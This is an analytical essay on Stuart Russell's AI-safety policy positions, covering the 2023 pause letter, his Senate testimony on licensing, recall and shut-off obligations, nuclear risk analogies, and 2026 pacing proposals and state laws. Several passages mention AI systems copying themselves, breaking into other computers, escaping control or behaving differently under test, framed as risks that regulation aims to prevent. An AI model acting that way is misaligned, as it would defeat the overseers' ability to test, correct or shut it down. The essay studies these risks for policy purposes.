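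This had several earlier causes. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, while high interest rates and long delays made plants much more expensive. In 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, and they cancelled many of their existing orders. Chernobyl then made recovery harder, particularly in Europe, where Italy closed all its plants. But the industry survived, and more than 400 reactors were running worldwide in 2023.

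Astral Codex Ten instead blames regulation, saying that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, created in 1975, prevented any new plant from being built until 2023. This exaggerates, because dozens of American reactors opened after 1975, though companies had ordered or begun building nearly all of them earlier. Stricter rules did raise costs and lengthen construction. The history of nuclear power therefore supports both the argument that an accident can turn the public against a technology and the argument that heavy regulation can help stop its growth.

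Chernobyl is also an odd example of an unregulated industry. Russell said in the same interview that nuclear power had faced regulation "from the beginning" and that the industry put most of its effort into safety, while the designers of Chernobyl had cut corners. In his account, one badly designed plant damaged the industry in many countries, including those with better safety standards. A careful AI company could suffer in the same way from a careless rival's accident, which gives it a commercial reason to want common rules, but not necessarily a halt in training.

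### China

Opponents of the pause often argued that it would benefit China. Meyer quotes the investor Daniel Petre, who asked, if the large American companies stopped, "do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?" Russell replied that it was illogical to do something bad because China was going to do it, and that China had in any case announced rules stricter than anything the United States was likely to adopt.

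Whether the argument is illogical depends on whether the systems countries are racing to build can be controlled. If any country that builds an uncontrollable system endangers everybody, an American laboratory gains nothing by building one first. FLI took this view, writing that nobody "wins" by developing such a system. But if the next few models are controllable and useful to armies or businesses, a country that stops loses something when its rival continues. Russell did not expect GPT-4 to go seriously out of control, so he could not dismiss that possibility for its immediate successors.

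Russell's account of the Chinese rules was reasonable at the time but soon went out of date. China's April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate. He pointed out that LLMs are built to produce plausible text and cannot guarantee that it is true, so a strict reading would force companies to withdraw their models. The final version, issued in July, asked providers to take effective measures to make the content more accurate and reliable. It also exempted organisations that developed models without offering them to the Chinese public. At the end of August, Baidu and other Chinese companies opened their chatbots to the general public.

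Even the draft dealt mainly with services for the public. It would have banned release without permission, but a company could have kept training larger models while it waited.

FLI also answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That was probably right in 2023, when Chinese companies had no model equal to GPT-4 and the United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones. A six-month pause now could erase most of American companies' lead if China did not join, so an agreement that includes China matters much more than it did when Russell signed.

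### The length of the pause

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligent machines to kill everyone unless people stop building them, refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. In *Time*, on the day the letter became public, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. He wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). Few governments would risk war this way, but he was right that six months would not solve the control problem.

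Ng thought six months was too short for the opposite reason. If AGI was 50 years away, he saw little use in pausing for half a year and then carrying on with the work. On his estimate, the pause would add 1% to the time available. On Hinton's shortest estimate, five years, it would add 10%, a modest but worthwhile gain.

Another objection is that the pause would make progress more sudden. Chips would keep improving while laboratories waited, so the first models trained afterwards could be much larger than the last ones trained before. Astral Codex Ten calls this a compute overhang. Better chips alone would have only a small effect during a six-month pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it rises by about 19% in six months. The jump would be larger if companies also saved up money and chips, and it would grow each time the pause was extended.

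The Future of Life Institute conceded that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped the pause would help create the political will for them. The work was at an early stage even for Russell, who told the World Economic Forum some weeks after the letter that he was "not yet ready" to list the rules governments should write, apart from a few clear ones such as a ban on AI systems impersonating people. He had a fuller set of proposals by July, but legislatures take far longer to agree on rules.

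A pause of fixed length has little value if the rules are not ready when it ends, but one that lasts until they are ready could go on for years. In the September debate, according to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for simply stopping for six months. Some participants preferred to delay the pause until just before dangerous systems arrived, when safety researchers would have better models to study, though they admitted that the moment might go unrecognised. Others wanted a pause that lasted until a regulator was ready. The Future of Life Institute later moved closer to the second position. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would end only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

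### What happened in the six months

No major laboratory announced a pause. In May 2023 Google said that it was training Gemini, a family of models meant to compete with GPT-4. In July Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI. In September Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads FLI, told The Guardian (2023) that companies had kept going because they were caught in a "race to the bottom", and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

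OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked. In April, Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by video that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". He did not present this as a response to the letter. He complained that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly said GPT-5 was already in training, and that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE). He also said that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, with safety problems that the letter had "totally left out" (The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*). The company could continue that work without breaking its promise not to train GPT-5.

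Russell nevertheless told the World Economic Forum that Altman had "essentially" agreed with the letter, because Altman wanted strict safety criteria and governments to enforce them. Russell may have been thinking of a tweet, reproduced by TechStory, in which Altman listed "an effective global regulatory framework" among the things needed for a good future with AGI. Altman agreed that the industry needed more caution and some regulation, but he said at the same April event that the letter was not "the optimal way to address it". He therefore accepted Russell's broader aim but rejected the pause itself.

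Russell also correctly reported that Altman no longer saw ever-larger language models as the way forward. Meyer (2023) covered that remark in April in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*. Altman was making a prediction about engineering, and OpenAI was working on GPT-5 before the end of the year.

Governments did more than the companies, though none ordered a general halt in training. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April over privacy concerns. In June, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models to the EU's draft AI law. Campaigners asked the US Federal Trade Commission to freeze new releases of OpenAI's models, and in July it opened an investigation into the company but did not stop the releases. That month the White House obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies, including a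 promise to test their systems before release.

Russell said in May that the British government was failing to protect people from the danger of superintelligent machines (Freeman, 2023, *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against 'existential threat'*). The following month the prime minister announced an international summit on AI safety, which took place in November.

When the six months ended, FLI pointed to the EU's draft law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House as signs of progress (Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023)). The letter probably helped put AI on politicians' agendas, but the success of ChatGPT would have drawn their attention anyway, and the EU had already proposed its law in 2021. Russell said he did not know whether the letter had anything to do with China's draft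 rules.

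## The safety rules Russell proposed to the Senate

When Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, he neither asked for a pause nor defended the letter, aloud or in his written testimony. The closest he came was to quote Geoffrey Hinton's view that companies should not scale up their models further until they knew whether they could control them, which he cited as evidence that AGI was getting closer. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, raised the idea of a pause himself but dismissed it, saying "I don't think it's going to happen," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law officers. None of the three witnesses took up the point, although Russell and Yoshua Bengio had both signed the letter. The third was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic.

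Russell argued for standing rules instead, and many of them matched measures that FLI had listed in the letter.

| The letter, March 2023 | Russell's testimony, July 2023 |
|---|---|
| A pause in training of at least six months | No request for a pause |
| Safety protocols written by laboratories and independent experts | Safety requirements set by government |
| New regulatory authorities | A federal agency with power to write rules |
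| Tracking of capable systems and computing power | Licences for providers, and registration of hardware, software and possibly large training runs |
| Watermarks and records of origin | Enforceable standards for labels and origin, and a right to know when one is dealing with a machine |
| Audits and certificates | Support for third-party testing |
| Liability for harm | Recall, possible fines, and some liability for releasing models that are easy to misuse |
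| Public money for safety research | More federal money and an international research organisation |
| Institutions to cope with disruption | A warning about lost jobs, which he said needed policies beyond the subcommittee's scope |

He also made demands that are not in the letter, including a compulsory shut-off mechanism, an international coordinating body, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and computers that refuse to run unsafe software. Apart from the pause, his proposals differ from the letter mainly in who writes the rules. FLI wanted laboratories to help write the safety protocols. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, he said no.

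### The burden of proof

In his written testimony, Russell argued that governments require providers of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches to show that a product meets stated safety criteria before they sell it, and if they can't, "so be it". Software companies, by contrast, usually release what they like, and somebody else has to prove afterwards that it did harm.

The principle needs a criterion, and Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write one that would prohibit only systems that threaten human existence. A ban on all LLMs would be too broad, while a dangerous system might pass a test for known kinds of bad behaviour. Regulators also could not approve a standard design, as they do for nuclear plants, because nobody had a design that was reasonably assured to be safe. He wrote that if existing methods of controlling models' behaviour were reactors, they would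 "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

He therefore proposed that, at a minimum, a system must not copy itself, break into other computers, defame real people or help terrorists make biological weapons. He called such requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety.

These rules would therefore not prevent the catastrophe that made him want a pause, except by pushing developers towards research that might one day supply a better criterion. They also apply mainly at release. A company that trained a very capable system and used it only internally might have to register the training run, but would not have to prove anything about the system.

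### From licences to locked hardware

Russell thought licensing and registration need not be a heavy burden. He wrote that restaurants in the United States need about ten permits to open, and about 50,000 new restaurants open every year. The comparison shows that an industry can survive permit requirements, but restaurant inspectors can tell whether a kitchen is clean. An AI regulator could use a register to find out who was training which systems, but not whether those systems were safe.

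The right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine is simpler, though harder to enforce for text than for images. Russell suggested a large red frame around machine-made pictures. For text, he described a proposal from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, for developers to keep an encrypted store of everything their models produce. A social media platform could then check a passage against the store without seeing anyone's private conversations. The check would miss text from a model run on someone's own computer without such a store.

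Russell proposed what he called a termination obligation, which would require providers to build in a demonstrably effective way to shut down a system and all its copies, and to use it if, for example, the system began to replicate itself. A company can shut down a model fairly easily while it runs on the company's own servers. As Amodei told the senators, the company can also change the model or cut off a user. It loses that control once it publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download.

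Russell wanted a federal agency because Congress could not pass new laws as fast as the technology changed. The EU had already had to add a section on LLMs to its draft AI law because legislators had not had them in mind when drafting began. An agency would also bring expertise into government and let the United States present a single position abroad. Blumenthal worried that the industry would capture the agency, and suggested letting individuals sue companies as a check. Russell mentioned the bodies that oversee nuclear energy, civil aviation and shipping as possible models for international coordination. He thought agreement was possible because every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control.

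None of this would stop someone who ignored the law, so Russell's most ambitious proposal was for computers that run only programs known to be safe. Ordinary computers run any program that has not been identified as malicious. At first the hardware could check for a digital signature from an authorised producer. Later, each program would carry a mathematical proof of its safety. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a computer can check one quickly. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories costing tens of billions of dollars, so a government would have few manufacturers to regulate.

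Computer scientists have used this technique, called proof-carrying code, to prove limited properties, such as that a program will not access memory it has no right to use. But to prove that a model will not help anyone make a weapon, someone would first have to define that claim precisely, so the hardware proposal depends on the same missing criterion as the rest. The signature version avoids this problem but requires an authority to decide whose software deserves a signature. Existing computers would also still run any software. Russell called the change "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

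### Recall and private money

Russell particularly emphasised recall, which means removing systems that behave unacceptably from the market. When Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked each witness for one or two recommendations, Russell recommended an agency and recall.

His reason was financial. He told the senators that about $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build AGI, roughly ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation, so no government agency could match it. His written testimony gives $20 billion for the first three months of 2023, or about $6.7 billion a month. Either way, public research grants would be small beside private investment. Recall would make companies spend their own money on safety. If a system broke a rule, its developer would have to withdraw it until they could show that the system would never break the rule again,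 and a developer who couldn't show this might go bankrupt.

Suppose a recall would cost a company $6 billion in lost sales. A $500 million research programme that cut the chance of a recall from 20% to 10% would save $600 million on average, so it would be worth paying for. Without the threat of recall, the same research might bring the company nothing.

The incentive works only if the regulator finds out about violations. Russell said that a duty to report incidents would have to come first, and all three witnesses supported one. But the threat of recall also gives companies a strong reason to hide incidents, which is one argument for outside inspectors. The regulator must also be willing to act. Russell complained that the government already failed to enforce its ban on automated calls to people who had opted out, and estimated that companies broke it hundreds of billions of times a year.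 His estimate was much too high, since Americans receive about 50 billion automated calls a year, legal and illegal, but weak enforcement was a real problem. Withdrawing a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would be far harder politically than fining a telemarketer.

A standard of "never again" is also severe. ChatGPT had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of paying bribes. Under a literal rule against defamation, a regulator would have had to withdraw it at once, along with any other LLM that made up facts about people. Russell accepted this, saying that LLMs' lack of any notion of truth was "no excuse". A regulator would probably need to distinguish a false sentence about a mayor from instructions for causing a pandemic. Amodei supported recall for the more modest reason that some systems would pass their tests and later turn out to be unsafe.

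### The nuclear standard

As a model of progress in safety Russell again chose nuclear power. He believed that regulators had first required designers to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, then once in a million, and now once in 10 million. Engineers state such figures per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. The world has about 400 power reactors, so it accumulates about 400 reactor-years annually. If every reactor just met the standard, the results would be:

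| Accidents allowed | Expected interval with 400 reactors |
|---|---|
| One per 10,000 reactor-years | 10,000 ÷ 400 = 25 years |
| One per million reactor-years | 1,000,000 ÷ 400 = 2,500 years |
| One per 10 million reactor-years | 10,000,000 ÷ 400 = 25,000 years |

Engineers have to calculate the figure because no one has watched reactors for 10 million years. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the chance that every safeguard fails. If a plant loses outside power once in ten years and has two separate backups that each fail one time in 100, it will lose all power about once in 100,000 years. Engineers then add the results for every event on the list.

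The calculated accident rate is only as reliable as the list of possible failures and the assumption that safeguards fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators. By 2023 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with core meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident in about 7,000 reactor-years, somewhat worse than even the oldest standard Russell cited.

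For AI, a regulator would first have to define what counts as an accident and choose a unit of exposure, such as one copy of a model running for a year. If a company runs a million copies of one model, a rate of one accident per 10 million copy-years means that company alone should expect one every ten years. Since the copies share the same faults, many could fail together. The regulator would also need a reasonably complete list of the ways a model can go wrong, the chance of each failure, and evidence that the safeguards don't share a weakness. Users looking for ways round the safeguards make all these estimates unstable.

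Testing alone cannot provide the figure. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 10 million would therefore take about 30 million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and they would be worthless if the system behaved differently under test. Russell therefore preferred mathematical guarantees. Amodei put testing and measurement first, although he said the science was in its infancy. Neither approach could have produced a nuclear-style figure in 2023, and Russell said that the understanding of AI, unlike nuclear engineering, was still in its infancy.

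### Whether safety costs innovation

Russell told the subcommittee that "there is no real tradeoff between safety and innovation" because a system that harms people is not good AI. He still held this view in July 2025, when he told a Chinese news service that only AI that people can trust and control has value (Jin (2025), in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*).

Russell noted that the human ratings that reduced ChatGPT's racist remarks and dangerous advice also made it more useful. He also recalled that when Congress forced credit card companies to print their interest rates and fees prominently, the companies began to compete on them. A safety standard could similarly lead AI companies to compete on safety.

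But the claim is wrong in general, as Russell's own proposals show. A rule that keeps a product off the market until its maker proves it safe will delay some safe products. Proving safety also takes money that companies could spend on other things, and large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. Amodei, who agreed with much of Russell's programme, said there were "many areas where there's important tradeoffs", though he did not think incident reporting was one of them.

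The cost of a delay can be roughly calculated from Russell's estimate that AGI has a present value of $14 quadrillion, or $14,000 trillion. At a discount rate of 5% a year, receiving it a year late costs about $670 trillion. In money alone, the delay would pay for itself if it raised the chance of a good outcome by a twentieth, for example from 80% to 84%. People should readily accept that trade if they think the danger is serious and refuse it if they think the danger is negligible. Russell's argument would have been stronger if he had admitted the cost and said it was worth paying.

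### Russell's statements after the hearing

That autumn, Russell again proposed a pause, but in a different form. He and other experts called for governments to be ready to license the most capable future systems and to "pause development in response to worrying capabilities", Common Dreams reported. Evidence of danger would trigger the pause, which would last until adequate protections were ready.

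Russell (2023) focused on the burden of proof in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a Senate forum on 6 December 2023. He conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement, but said regulators could at least demand proof that a system would not cross certain "red lines": copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. In July he had mainly described what should happen after a violation, but he now wanted proof before release as well as the removal of systems that crossed the lines.

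He also tried to extend recall to models that anyone can download. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. But in the same statement he wrote that it was "trivially easy" to remove the safety training from such models. Someone able to do that could probably also run the model without the shutdown code unless the hardware prevented it, so this rule would probably depend on his proposal for new computers.

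In October 2025 Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. He said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Another signatory called it a "global ban" in Asia Times.

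Russell's reading fits his usual principle better than it fits the text. Nobody says that governments ban medicines by requiring trials first, but drug companies may develop a medicine before they have shown that it is safe, whereas the prohibition covers development itself. The prohibition would also stay in place until there was strong public support, which is not a safety requirement. As he had with the 2023 letter, Russell described a demand to stop building something as though it were a condition on selling it.

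### The 2026 calls to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Russell, who works at a university, did not sign it, but Anca Dragan of Google and Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who had written with him on how social media algorithms manipulate users, did. The employees wanted governments and companies to have a way of slowing down together, which had not existed when FLI called for its pause. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

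In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider control over the pace of progress. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

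Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic voluntarily adopted 14 days and delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. The wait would restrict how a company uses its own model internally, which Russell's release rules mostly don't cover. It would also apply after each big advance, unlike the single pause FLI had wanted.

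The waiting period is also weaker than Russell's principle because it ends on a fixed date, whereas his principle would require the developer to wait until it could show that the system was safe. Three months might be enough for evaluators to find a fault, but probably not for researchers to solve the control problem. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and favoured pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement.

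Amodei did keep two protections that Russell would probably welcome. He wrote that states should remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that companies that obey the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### What has become law

American states have enacted parts of Russell's programme, mostly those that give the public and regulators information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The state has already opened its register of large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).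 Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Large developers in these states therefore have to report incidents, or soon will, a duty Russell regarded as the first step towards recall. But none of the three laws makes a developer prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. Russell also wanted penalties that could put a company out of business, and the ones in these laws are far smaller. New York's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

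Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing and an independent oversight body in their September 2023 framework for legislation, but Congress has not enacted it. The United States has no federal AI agency of the kind Russell described, no licensing of advanced models, no general duty to build in a shut-off mechanism and no requirement for hardware that checks software. It also has no general ban on algorithms that can decide to kill. The right to know that he proposed exists only in part. A 2018 California law, for example, forbids companies to use undisclosed bots to sell things or influence votes.

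The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it created no legally binding rules, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Russell had objected to the voluntary promises of July 2023 because companies promised only to "give significant attention" to dangerous behaviour. The audits in the 2026 accord are more concrete, but a company can still abandon the accord without penalty.

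International coordination has also advanced only a little. Amodei noted that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than the coordinating body Russell wanted.

The EU's AI Act, whose early drafters Russell advised, comes closer to his proposals. It requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also allows the European Commission to ask a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine the company if it refuses.
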